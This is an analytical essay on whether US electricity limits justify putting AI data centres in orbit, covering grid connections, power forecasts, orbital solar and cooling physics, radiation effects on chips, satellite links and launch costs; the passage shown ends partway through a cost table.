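A developer who wants a gigawatt from the grid first asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load, and the developer waits behind earlier applicants. If they can't carry it, somebody has to pay for new equipment and the utility has to build it. *马斯克为何警告AI电力瓶颈* (光年亲历录, 2026), an AI-written digest of Musk's public remarks, says that SpaceX needed a year to connect its Colossus 2 site even though a high-voltage line ran beside it. SpaceX used gas turbines and large batteries in the meantime. In Kentucky, a utility has filed plans to serve a TeraWulf data centre campus that could need a gigawatt by 2029.

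Data centers need enough power stations in their region as well as a grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power companies commit to having capacity available in a future year. EconoTimes reported that the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity PJM considers necessary for reliability, even though the price reached the legal maximum. The shortfall is about 4% of the requirement. PJM said the shortfall meant thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that customers would go without power.

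New long-distance lines would let regions share power. 虎嗅网's *马斯克预警AI行业电力缺口* (2026) reports that three grid operators, in Texas, the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states, won approval in 2026 for $75 billion of grid expansion. They plan to roughly quadruple the US network of 765-kilovolt lines, the country's highest voltage, to 10,000 miles.

Data centres also need transformers, to reduce the hundreds of thousands of volts on transmission lines to a level their equipment can use. Manufacturers are adding capacity slowly. GE Vernova announced in November 2026 that it would expand a transformer factory in Louisiana, but the factory will not reach full production until 2028. Developers opening data centres before then have to compete for the output of existing factories.

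Developers who order their own gas plants instead of relying on the grid also face long waits. S&P Global (2026) cites rising costs and long lead times for new gas plants. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, also cites a shortage of turbines. Gas accounts for only 6.3 of the 86 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2026. SpaceX appears unable to buy turbines on time. According to 光年亲历录, it intends to build a foundry for turbine blades in Texas, which it hopes will bring its plants into service up to 18 months sooner.

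Solar and wind farms are quicker to build, but the federal government has made them harder to finance and permit. Congress ended their tax credits early, so a project qualifies only if construction began by July 2026 or it enters service by the end of 2027. Taylor and Reolfi describe how the Trump administration has also blocked permits on federal land, including for what would have been the country's largest solar project, and banned imports of solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid. Courts have reversed some of these measures. Power companies cancelled 13.1 gigawatts of clean projects in 2025, compared with 1.5 gigawatts of fossil fuel projects. This weakens the case that the United States has no choice but to put AI computing in orbit, because the government could issue the permits if it thought a lack of electricity was making the country lose to China.

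Local opposition is harder to overrule. 董 reported that most Americans oppose more data centres in their area, according to polls, mainly because of electricity bills and noise. President Trump wants the data centres built, but he has insulted their opponents and probably persuaded few of them. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, counted about $130 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in a single quarter, according to 虎嗅网. At Musk's figure of $35 billion for a data centre of roughly a gigawatt, those projects would total less than 4 gigawatts, and some will go ahead later.

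The bank JPMorgan found from satellite images that developers had not started building more than 60% of the American data centres due for completion in 2027, and that another 7% were behind schedule. Musk told Baron that outside contractors take about two and a half years to build a data centre, while SpaceX takes eight or nine months. A site without foundations in the autumn of 2026 can open in 2027 only if its builder works at close to SpaceX's speed. A shortage of skilled workers may prevent that. Mark Zuckerberg told the same G20 meeting that Meta already could not find enough of them for its data centres.

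### Ways round the grid

Most of these delays affect anyone who needs a large new grid connection, but Musk has shown that a company can do without one for a while. He told Baron that SpaceX built a power plant of more than a gigawatt for its Memphis site in about a year, a fifth of the usual time, according to 网易. This is Musk's own account of a company that was willing to pay for speed and arrange its own equipment. Still, a pace that fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that power on the ground is out of reach. SpaceX evidently doesn't think it is out of reach either. Wallstreetcn, which published 董, reported in August that the company was aiming for 20 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2027, more than the whole shortfall Musk described to the G20.

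Other companies could copy what was done in Memphis only as fast as they could buy generators, and gas plants are no more popular with their neighbours than data centres are. Some companies are avoiding turbines by using fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, has agreed to install 900 megawatts of them at data centres in several countries for the Japanese company NTT DATA, with the first deliveries in 2027.

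Epoch AI has argued that power need not stop the growth of American AI, mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. A company with expensive chips can pay well above the normal price for power and still make a profit, so it can use sources that would be too expensive for a steelworks. The argument is persuasive about cost, but paying more doesn't always get equipment delivered sooner. If every AI company bids for the same turbines, the price rises at once, while supply grows only once manufacturers have built new factories.

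Solar with batteries avoids the turbine queue. To supply one gigawatt day and night, a developer needs about 4 gigawatts of panels and enough batteries for perhaps 16 hours, or 16 gigawatt-hours, plus some backup for cloudy weeks. Grid batteries typically run for up to four hours at full power, so the 24 gigawatts of batteries that American developers plan to add in 2026 would hold about 96 gigawatt-hours. That could power 6 gigawatts of data centres overnight if the batteries served nothing else.

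That is not much, but the industry is growing fast. American battery capacity grew by an average of 70% a year over three years to reach 43.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). Operators added only 8.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, so they would have to build faster in the second half to meet the year's plan. Walton reports in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables* (2026) that they could add more than 26 gigawatts in 2027. Texas is furthest ahead. EIA expects solar generation there to rise from 56 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 106 in 2027, and battery capacity to grow from about 15 gigawatts to 37. The extra solar generation is equivalent to an average output of nearly 6 gigawatts.

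A cheaper method is to use less electricity when demand is highest. Utilities build enough power stations for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and much of that capacity is idle for the rest of the year. Suppose a data centre agreed to disconnect from the grid for the worst 1% of hours, about 88 a year, and either ran on its own batteries and generators or paused its work. The utility could then serve it the rest of the time with existing plants, provided the local lines had enough capacity. By Musk's figures, a gigawatt of AI compute earns around $50 billion a year. Pausing for 88 hours would cost about $500 million, while waiting a year for a connection would cost $50 billion. In PJM's region, customers willing to cut 7 gigawatts at peak times would have closed the gap in the July auction without new power stations.

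American companies can also build abroad. Musk recommended this to the G20, inviting governments to "construct a lot of power and offer that to AI companies". The host country would collect taxes and fees, he said, but an American owner would keep much of the profit, as his argument about wealth requires. A foreign government could change the terms or cut off the power in a dispute. Still, Musk's recommendation is hard to reconcile with his claim that orbit is the only way to compete.

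### The demand forecast for 2030

Musk's claim conflates what the United States will need by 2030 with what it would need to add 200 gigawatts or more every year. Forecasts for 2030 vary so much that whether the country can build enough power on the ground by then depends on which one is right.

Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, estimates that data centres use 5% of the country's electricity and that this could roughly triple by 2035. That is about 24 gigawatts now and about 40 in 2030 if growth is steady. The US could easily supply another 16 gigawatts in four years.

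An estimate based on chip production is much higher. If 72% of the chips Musk expects to be made in 2027 went to the United States, matching its share of AI compute since 2022, they would draw about 29 gigawatts. If production stayed at that level through 2030, US demand would rise by about 115 gigawatts over the four years. If production kept growing by 45% a year, the middle of Musk's range, demand would rise by about 220 gigawatts. These three figures exclude power for cooling.

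Taylor and Reolfi count about 285 gigawatts of American power projects that developers are planning or building, almost all due by 2031. If the mix of power sources were the same as in the plans for 2026, these projects would supply about 70 gigawatts on average. The figure may be somewhat higher because the share of gas is growing, but factories, electric cars and other users will also use some of the power.

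The United States can probably meet demand in 2030 if demand grows by about 100 gigawatts. On-site power plants, flexible data centres and foreign sites would have to cover the roughly 45 gigawatts that current plans don't, and more if other users take a large share of the planned power. That gap is large, but SpaceX alone is aiming for nearly half that amount by the end of 2027. Current plans come nowhere near meeting growth of 220 gigawatts.

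A shortage in 2027 is quite likely in either of the chip-based cases. The power stations planned for 2026 would supply about 21 gigawatts on average, and 29 gigawatts of new chips would arrive a year later. Musk's figure of a 15-gigawatt shortage worldwide is therefore reasonable, though he did not name the analysts. A shortage of that size would leave chips in warehouses for months and raise the price of computing, but it would not show that the United States could never power them.

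### Adding 200 gigawatts every year

Musk is right about the American grid at this scale. To supply another 200 gigawatts of constant power each year, the country would have to add almost ten times the average output it plans to add in 2026. Solar alone would require 800 gigawatts of new panels a year, two and a half times China's record. Gas alone would require about 235 gigawatts of new plants a year, compared with the 6.3 planned for 2026. SpaceX would have to repeat its Memphis project nearly 200 times a year, or nearly 1,000 times to add a terawatt a year. EIA's long-range projection, which Taylor and Reolfi cite, shows American electricity demand rising by 25% to 50% between 2025 and 2050. That is 120 to 240 gigawatts over 25 years, roughly what AI would add in a single year under Musk's scenario.

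China can't add 200 gigawatts a year either. Its electricity use grew by 56 gigawatts in 2025, and all the power stations it added that year could supply about 155 at most, on a generous estimate. Chinese government guidance puts data centres' electricity use at 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网), which is an average of 91 gigawatts for all the country's data centres combined. To keep pace, the United States would need to add at most tens of gigawatts a year, which is hard to do on the ground but much easier than adding 200.

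There also won't be enough chips to use that much power any time soon. If chip production grew by 45% a year from Musk's figure for 2027, the American share would not pass 200 gigawatts a year until about 2033. That would give manufacturers of turbines, transformers and batteries until then to expand. They would have less time if Musk succeeded with Terafab, the factory he hopes will make a terawatt of chips a year, because the chips he wants to send into orbit would overwhelm the grid if they were used on the ground.

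## What changes when a computer runs on sunlight in orbit

Musk's argument depends on AI chips running well in orbit, and they probably can when the work is answering users' questions. A solar panel in the right orbit receives more than four times as much sunlight in a year as one in an American desert, and the radiator SpaceX has described for its first Starmind satellite is about large enough to cool the chips. But radiation, the lack of repair crews and slow links between satellites make orbit much less suitable for training large models.

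Both Russian reports of the Baron interview said that computing in space would use energy more efficiently. This could mean that each solar panel yields more energy, that storage and cooling take less equipment and energy, or that chips do more computation per unit of energy. Orbit greatly increases a panel's yield and reduces the need for storage and cooling power, but it does not by itself make chips more efficient.

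### More energy from each panel

Above the atmosphere, a square metre of panel facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight. On the ground, the air absorbs or scatters part of this, and about 1,000 watts get through when the sky is clear and the Sun is high:

1,361 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.36

This is roughly the 30% gain that Musk described to Baron. It compares orbit with a desert at noon, when sunlight on the ground is strongest. Over a whole year, including nights and hours when the Sun is low, the gain is much larger.

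Most satellites in low orbit also spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of this by following the line between day and night. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit, and at the right height and angle the plane turns once a year, so it stays at the same angle to the Sun. At 600 kilometres the satellite still passes through the shadow for up to 20 minutes per orbit during about three months of the year, and loses about 4% of the year's sunlight.

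The table compares a square metre of panel in each place. The desert panel turns to follow the Sun and averages 30% of its noon sunlight, somewhat better than the 25% typical of American solar farms.

| | Dawn-dusk orbit | US desert |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest sunlight | 1,361 W | about 1,000 W |
| Average over the year | about 1,300 W | about 300 W |
| Sunlight received in a year | about 11,400 kWh | about 2,600 kWh |

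*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out Google's Project Suncatcher, gives a gain of up to eight times over a panel on the ground at mid-latitudes. That would mean the ground panel averages only 170 watts, which fits a fixed panel somewhere cloudier than a desert. Musk knows that the advantage exceeds 30%, since he also told Baron that it is always sunny in space, so he undersold his case by quoting the noon figure.

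The gain in electricity could be smaller than the gain in sunlight. Quartz (2026) reported that the panels on SpaceX's satellite produce 250 watts per square metre, or 18% of the sunlight that reaches them. Good panels on the ground convert about 23%. At those efficiencies, a square metre of panel in orbit would produce about three and a half times as much electricity as one in the desert.

Launching the panels takes energy too, but not enough to cancel the gain. Each Starship launch burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, which contains about 15 gigawatt-hours of energy. If the rocket carried 100 tonnes of satellites that produced 70 kilowatts per tonne, as SpaceX plans, they would generate that much energy in about three months.

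### Less storage and less power for cooling

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs 20 minutes of battery storage, compared with 16 hours for a solar-powered data centre on the ground. For a computer that draws 120 kilowatts, that means 40 kilowatt-hours instead of 1,920, which is less than many electric cars carry. The operator could do without most of the 40 by pausing the work while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow. So Musk's "very tiny battery pack" is accurate for this orbit. It would be wrong for an ordinary low orbit, where the battery would have to run the computer for over half an hour on every orbit and would wear out much faster.

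Cooling offers a smaller saving. Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by dividing all the electricity it uses by the amount that reaches the computers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite ratios between 1.09 and 1.4 for American data centres that can run AI. Cooling and other overheads take 8% of the electricity at 1.09 and 29% at 1.4. A satellite can't save all of this, because it still has to run pumps to carry heat from its chips to its radiator, and it would save very little compared with the best data centres on the ground.

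### The same computation from each watt

How much computation a chip gets from a unit of energy depends on its transistors, its voltage and the precision of the numbers it works with. Launching the chip into orbit changes none of these. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia's computer for orbital data centres. It has 72 Rubin graphics processors and 36 Vera central processors, the same as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack on the ground. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), Nvidia projects a peak of 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second. Seventy-two Rubin processors reach the same peak on the ground.

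Chips in orbit could do slightly less useful work per unit of energy than chips on the ground. Transistors leak more current when they are hot, and designers have a reason to let the hardware run hot because it allows a smaller radiator. Checking for errors caused by radiation also uses some of the computing capacity. Chip efficiency matters even more in orbit than on the ground, because every extra watt requires more solar panel and more radiator.

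### The first Starmind satellite

SpaceX calls its first design AI1. Musk presented it in a June 2026 video, describing an AI satellite as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, the Miami Herald reported. He thought it was easier to design than a Starlink satellite, which needs complicated antennas.

SpaceX's project web page, *STARMIND*, gives the AI1 satellite a wingspan of 70 metres and a height of 20 metres when unfolded in orbit. Its computers draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. TechSpot (2026) gives its altitude as 600 kilometres and reports that Musk compared its power to that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, which draws 140 kilowatts. Each satellite is thus one data-centre rack with its own power supply and cooling. Solar panels that produce 250 watts per square metre would need an area of 600 square metres to supply 150 kilowatts.

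At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne, AI1 would weigh about 2.1 tonnes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the lighter version of the Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kilograms and generates 28 kilowatts, or about 49 kilowatts per tonne. AI1 would have to beat that by more than 40% while also carrying a rack of computers and a large radiator. The target is ambitious but not absurd, because AI1 saves weight on antennas and large panels can be lighter per square metre.

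The design has probably changed since June. In October, Jin (2026) reported in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* that each satellite would have more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels, 20% more than the International Space Station, and a wingspan of over 75 metres. Quartz had put the original panels at 150 kilowatts, which would have left nothing for pumps, lasers or charging the battery when the computer ran at its peak. The choice of chips may also have contributed to the change. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceX would base the first satellite on a Vera Rubin NVL72, which draws more power than the GB300 rack in Musk's comparison.

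### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A data centre on the ground passes this heat to the surrounding air, often with the help of evaporating water. In a vacuum there is no air to take it away, and space being cold doesn't help much by itself, as anyone who owns a vacuum flask can confirm. A satellite has to emit the heat as infrared light. The power a surface emits is:

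P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity ε is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would radiate, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a radiator 10% hotter in kelvins emits 46% more heat.

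24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) gives AI1 a radiator of 110 square metres. If it is a flat panel that radiates from both faces, the emitting area is 220 square metres. At the peak of 150 kilowatts, its temperature would be:

T = (150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220))^¼ ≈ 340 K

If the panel has 110 square metres on each face and both faces radiate, its temperature is about 67°C, which is manageable. If only one face radiates, or if the 110 square metres already includes both, the temperature is about 131°C. Liquid flowing directly between the chips and a radiator that hot would destroy the chips or force them to shut down. SpaceX could add a heat pump to make the radiator hotter than the chips, but the pump would use a lot of electricity. The 110 square metres therefore makes much more sense as the area of one face of a panel that radiates from both.

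At the average load of 120 kilowatts, a two-sided radiator would settle at about 322 K, or 48°C. Nvidia has said its Rubin racks on the ground can take cooling water as warm as 45°C. The water leaves a rack hotter than it enters, so the average temperature of the loop would be in the fifties. On this simple estimate, the radiator can handle the average load with little margin, and the chips would have to tolerate warmer liquid during long periods at peak power.

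The calculation leaves out several things, most of which make the radiator hotter. The Earth emits an average of about 240 watts of infrared per square metre. A vertical radiator would absorb about 12 kilowatts of this across its two faces, raising its temperature by about six degrees at peak load. Direct sunlight on a whole face with a good white coating would add perhaps 30 kilowatts, so the satellite has to keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun. This is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays on the same side. The parts of the radiator farthest from the pipes are cooler and emit less, and coatings degrade with age.

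If a satellite has only one coolant loop, a small piece of debris could also disable the whole satellite by puncturing the loop and causing a leak. Quartz reported that AI1 would have redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, which are grains of natural dust travelling at many kilometres a second.

Nvidia's December announcement supports this general layout but doesn't show whether the radiator is big enough. GeekRadar describes a liquid loop that carries heat from the processors to radiators that unfold in orbit. Nvidia supplies only the computer, and its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling and communications. Nvidia aims to make Kyber Galaxy a third as heavy and a third as large as the rack on the ground, but that goal also covers only the computer. Shrinking the computer reduces its mass but not the heat it produces. Nvidia gave a peak speed but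 not the speed the system can sustain, which depends on the radiator.

The larger solar panels reported in October would need a larger radiator if all their power went to the chips. Radiating 250 kilowatts at the same temperature takes about 180 square metres. A two-sided radiator with the original area of 110 square metres would reach 113°C. Even 180 square metres is small compared with the 1,000 square metres of solar panels such a satellite would need. Cooling in a vacuum is a serious engineering problem, but it doesn't make Musk's plan physically impossible.

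### What radiation does to AI chips

Outside the atmosphere, fast protons and heavier particles pass through electronics. Over the years, they damage chips by leaving electric charge in the insulating layers. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. The chip survives, but the computer may crash or, worse, keep running with a wrong number that nobody notices.

Engineers usually avoid these problems with radiation-hardened chips, which are many years behind the best commercial ones. Project Suncatcher depends on ordinary AI chips surviving, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Google's Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam at a cyclotron in Davis, California. They modified a heatsink so that the protons would reach the chip evenly while it ran at full power. The chip ran memory tests, calculations that made little use of memory, and a transformer, the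 type of model behind today's chatbots.

The team estimated that a chip in its chosen orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the mission's dose. One chip received 15,000 rads without any permanent failure that the team could attribute to the accumulated dose.

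Temporary errors were more common. An undetected error corrupted the results about once every 17 rads, which in orbit would be about nine times a year for each chip. If the chip answered one request per second, about one answer in three million would be affected. That hardly matters for a chatbot, whose answers are wrong far more often for other reasons. The memory also had an uncorrectable error about every 44 rads, or three to four times a year.

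Training is more sensitive because thousands of chips work on the same model, and a wrong number from one chip can spread to all the others. At nine silent errors per chip per year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every 35 seconds. Silent errors also happen on the ground, and training software can look for strange results and go back to a saved copy of the model, but nobody has shown that these methods can handle so many errors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

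The test is encouraging about chips wearing out, though it was gentler than space in some ways. The beam contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that deposit much more energy along their path. The results also apply to only one type of chip. Chips had been getting less sensitive to radiation as their transistors shrank, but according to the paper, this trend doesn't continue beyond the 5-nanometre manufacturing generation, which the newest AI chips have passed. Shielding also adds weight. Aluminium 10 millimetres thick weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so wrapping a box of half a cubic metre would take around 100 kilograms, which is a good reason for Nvidia to make the computer smaller.

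### The chips already in orbit

In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip on a SpaceX rocket. In December, the company said it had used the chip to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare and to run Gemma, an open model from Google. This is probably the Nvidia satellite that Musk mentioned to Baron. The test showed that a powerful commercial chip can train a model in orbit and return useful results.

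It was a much easier test than AI1 will be. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so AI1's computers would produce around 200 times as much heat at their peak. Testing a single chip also can't show how often 72 of them will interrupt one another's work, and training a tiny model on one processor avoids the communication between processors that makes large training runs difficult.

Google's chips reached orbit more recently, on the other satellite Musk mentioned, and Rogers connects them with Project Suncatcher. Musk says they are working, which rules out an immediate failure, but a few weeks or months in orbit can't show that they will last five years. Error counts from this satellite would be especially useful because they would show how well the proton-beam test predicted errors in orbit.

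### Failures that nobody can repair

On the ground, a technician can replace a broken chip in a few minutes. In orbit it stays broken, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips as the simplest solution. Suppose that 5% of the working chips fail for good each year. At the end of a five-year life, a satellite would have 77% of its chips still working, and it would have averaged about 88% over that time. The owner would then need about 14% more chips than on the ground to do the same work, which is a real but bearable expense.

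A failure does more damage when one broken part disables others. GeekRadar reports that Kyber Galaxy has 18 compute blades, so each holds four graphics processors, and a fault in a blade's power supply could disable all four. If a pump, a solar array joint or the satellite's control computer failed without a backup, the whole satellite could be lost. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* points out that an orbital data centre has no technicians, repair crews or power grid. SpaceX has an advantage because it has run thousands of Starlink satellites without repairing them in orbit. It can also test every rack before launch and discard the chips that fail early.

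### Links between satellites

A large training run divides a model among many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the traffic in Google's training clusters at hundreds of gigabits per second for each chip. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, with Starlink's at the top of that range. If the 72 processors on an AI1 satellite shared one 100-gigabit link, each would get about 1.4 gigabits per second, less than a hundredth of what it would need. Several lasers per satellite would help but still wouldn't provide enough capacity.

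Google's solution is to fly the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so over long distances, halving the gap between satellites quadruples the light that reaches the receiver and the data it can carry. At short range, satellites could use the same sort of equipment that links computers in data centres on the ground, sending many colours of light through one telescope. With 24 colours at 400 gigabits per second each, a link would carry 9.6 terabits per second, close to the paper's requirement of 10.

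The paper's example is a flat cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres. All of them stay within a kilometre of the centre, and the distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, so the cluster changes shape twice per orbit and returns to its starting arrangement using almost no fuel. The Earth's bulge slowly pulls the cluster out of shape, but the team calculated that small adjustments to the orbits could keep the necessary corrections modest.

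So far, this design has been tested only in simulations and on a laboratory bench, where the team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap. That is about a twelfth of the target, and neither end was moving. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), Google's paper also doesn't explain in detail how the satellites would form a network or how well that network would perform.

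AI1 doesn't fit this design easily. Its wingspan is 70 metres or more, so satellites 100 metres apart would have at most 30 metres between their wingtips. Their radiators would also absorb some of each other's heat, a problem Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention for dense formations. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one long satellite instead of a formation. Each panel combines solar cells, chips and a radiator, and copper cables carry 800 gigabits per second over the half metre between panels. But a satellite large enough to train a leading model would be too big for any planned rocket, so people or robots would have to assemble it in orbit.

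### Training models or answering users

Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, needs much less communication. The 72 processors in a Vera Rubin rack have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up half a terabyte, so one satellite could hold the whole model and answer requests on its own. Sending it a new model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 40 seconds. Sending text would use a tiny fraction of that link's capacity. Even if the satellite produced a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the output would be 32 megabits per second.

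The delay is small too. A dawn-dusk satellite passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting, so at noon a user on the equator is about a quarter of the way round the world from it. Light takes about 75 milliseconds to travel there and back, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. Notebookcheck reports that AI1 would send its results through the Starlink network or directly to the ground by antenna or laser. Starlink already serves millions of people by radio, which works through cloud and can carry enough data for text. Lasers can carry more, and a NASA mission reached 200 gigabits per second from orbit to the ground in 2023. But clouds block lasers, and turbulent air distorts them.

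Nvidia is selling Kyber Galaxy for this type of work. Its product page describes the system as suited to inference, while the similar rack on the ground also trains models. Nvidia also wants to analyse satellite images in orbit, so that a satellite could send down a map of a flood instead of all its photographs. GeekRadar gives the example of Φsat-2, a European Space Agency satellite that already detects clouds in its own images. But satellites that photograph the Earth will never need anything like 200 gigawatts of computing a year, so Starmind can reach that size only by taking over work from data centres on the ground.

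There is plenty of such work, including part of training. Developers now improve their models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is much like answering users, and separate satellites could do it with little communication between them, sending only the results to a cluster on the ground that updates the model. Researchers are also developing ways to train with less frequent communication. An American company could therefore keep its tightly connected training clusters on the ground and move much of the rest to orbit, which would free power on the ground for training. This division would do little harm to the kind of lead over China that Musk described, because AI companies earn most of their money from customers who use finished models.

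## What computing in orbit costs compared with the ground

At today's launch price, a watt of AI computing costs about three times as much in orbit as on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, the threshold that SpaceX and others often cite, it would still cost about 30% more. Free sunlight saves little because electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre, and the chips cost the same wherever they run. These figures weaken Musk's claim that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI more than they weaken his claim about China, since a country that could get power no other way might well pay 30% extra.

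### Patel's objection

In February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel raised the cost objection with Musk on Cheeky Pint. He said energy is only 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data centre, and most of the rest is chips. Moving to orbit saves on energy but may raise the cost of chips, because nobody can service them there and they lose their value sooner.

If anything, Patel's figure was too high. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt American data centre on grid power that costs $8.5 billion a year. It assumes that the computers run at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

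1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

Electricity is 7% of the yearly cost, while Epoch AI puts servers at 60%. How long the servers last therefore affects that cost far more than the electricity bill does. If they lasted only three years, the data centre would cost about $13 billion a year.

Musk did not dispute the percentage, but answered that "the availability of energy is the issue". Patel pointed out that solar panels on 1% of American land could supply a terawatt around the clock. Musk replied that permits were hard to get, that tariffs on imported panels ran to several hundred percent, and that gas turbines were sold out through 2030. He agreed that without the tariffs it would be much easier to run his Colossus data centre on solar power. Patel concluded that going to space was "really a regulatory play". Musk's examples support this for solar power at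 least, because permits and tariffs are both matters of government policy.

Musk also argued that computing in orbit would be cheaper. He said Chinese solar cells cost 25 to 30 cents per watt, and that solar power in space would be ten times cheaper because each cell produces five times as much power and needs no batteries. But solar cells are already so cheap that getting them free would cut the cost of a data centre on the ground by only about 3%. Supplying one watt continuously there takes about four watts of cells, which cost $1.10, while a complete data centre costs around $33 per watt over five years.

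### What it costs to launch a kilogram

Published figures for today's launch price range from $1,400 to $3,600 per kilogram, depending on the rocket and how full it is. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 for SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 and $1,800 for the larger Falcon Heavy. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses a public Falcon 9 price that works out to about $3,400.

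Musk did not give Baron a starting point for his hundredfold cut in the cost of reaching orbit. ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* lists the launch costs in the document SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public: $18,500 per kilogram historically, $2,700 for Falcon 9 in 2010, $1,400 for Falcon Heavy in 2018, and a target below $185 for Starship. Because $185 is exactly a hundredth of the historical figure, Musk may have been comparing Starship with the rockets that came before SpaceX. If so, his hundredfold reduction would bring the cost close to the $200 threshold. A hundredfold reduction from today's Falcon 9 price would bring it to $34 per kilogram.

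How far the cost falls depends on how often each rocket flies:

cost per kilogram = (cost of building the rocket ÷ number of flights + cost of each flight) ÷ payload

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that does not sell satellites, estimates that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If both stages flew ten times, each flight would cost $9 million for the rocket and $5 million for operations, or $93 per kilogram with a payload of 150 tonnes. Twenty-five flights would reduce that to about $51, and fifty to about $32. A Falcon booster typically flies about 15 times, and the record is 33, so Starship would have to beat Falcon's record with both of its stages to reach $34 per kilogram. Fuel and ground operations alone cost $10 to $13 per kilogram.

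These are SpaceX's own costs, and its customers would pay more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that ten flights would lower SpaceX's cost to about $60, but customers could still pay nearly $250 if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. Computing in orbit could therefore be economical for SpaceX years before it is for a company that has to buy launches.

### The cost of one watt for five years

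The comparison below covers one watt of computing for answering users' requests, over five years. It rests on these assumptions:

- Chips and servers cost $25.60 in both places, the figure Forethought uses.
- A building with its power and cooling equipment costs $12. Harper, in *The $200/kg Threshold*, gives a range of $10 to $14 for what he calls the shell and core. It lasts 20 years, so five years of use cost $3.
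- A satellite costs $10 without its chips or its launch, and lasts five years. Harper allows $8. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*, from a firm of technology analysts, puts satellite hardware at $22 now and says it has to fall to $11.
- The satellite weighs 14.3 grams per watt, which is SpaceX's target of 70 kilowatts per tonne.
- Electricity on the ground costs 60 cents a year, from Epoch AI's inputs.
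- Staff, maintenance and taxes cost 30 cents a year on the ground, in line with *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. Operating the satellites costs the same.
- Satellites lose 10% of their computing capacity each year to failures that nobody can repair.

Turyshev gives a formula for the last item. If the yearly rate of loss is λ and the planned life is T years, the owner has to pay for this many times as much hardware to get the same work done:

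λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)) = 0.5 ÷ (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 1.27

The table adds this 27% to the satellite and the launch but not to the chips, because the owner of a data centre on the ground also has to replace failed chips.

| Dollars per watt over five years | Ground | Orbit at $3,400/kg | Orbit at $200/kg | Orbit at $34/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Building or satellite | 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
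| Launch | 0 | 48.6 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Electricity | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
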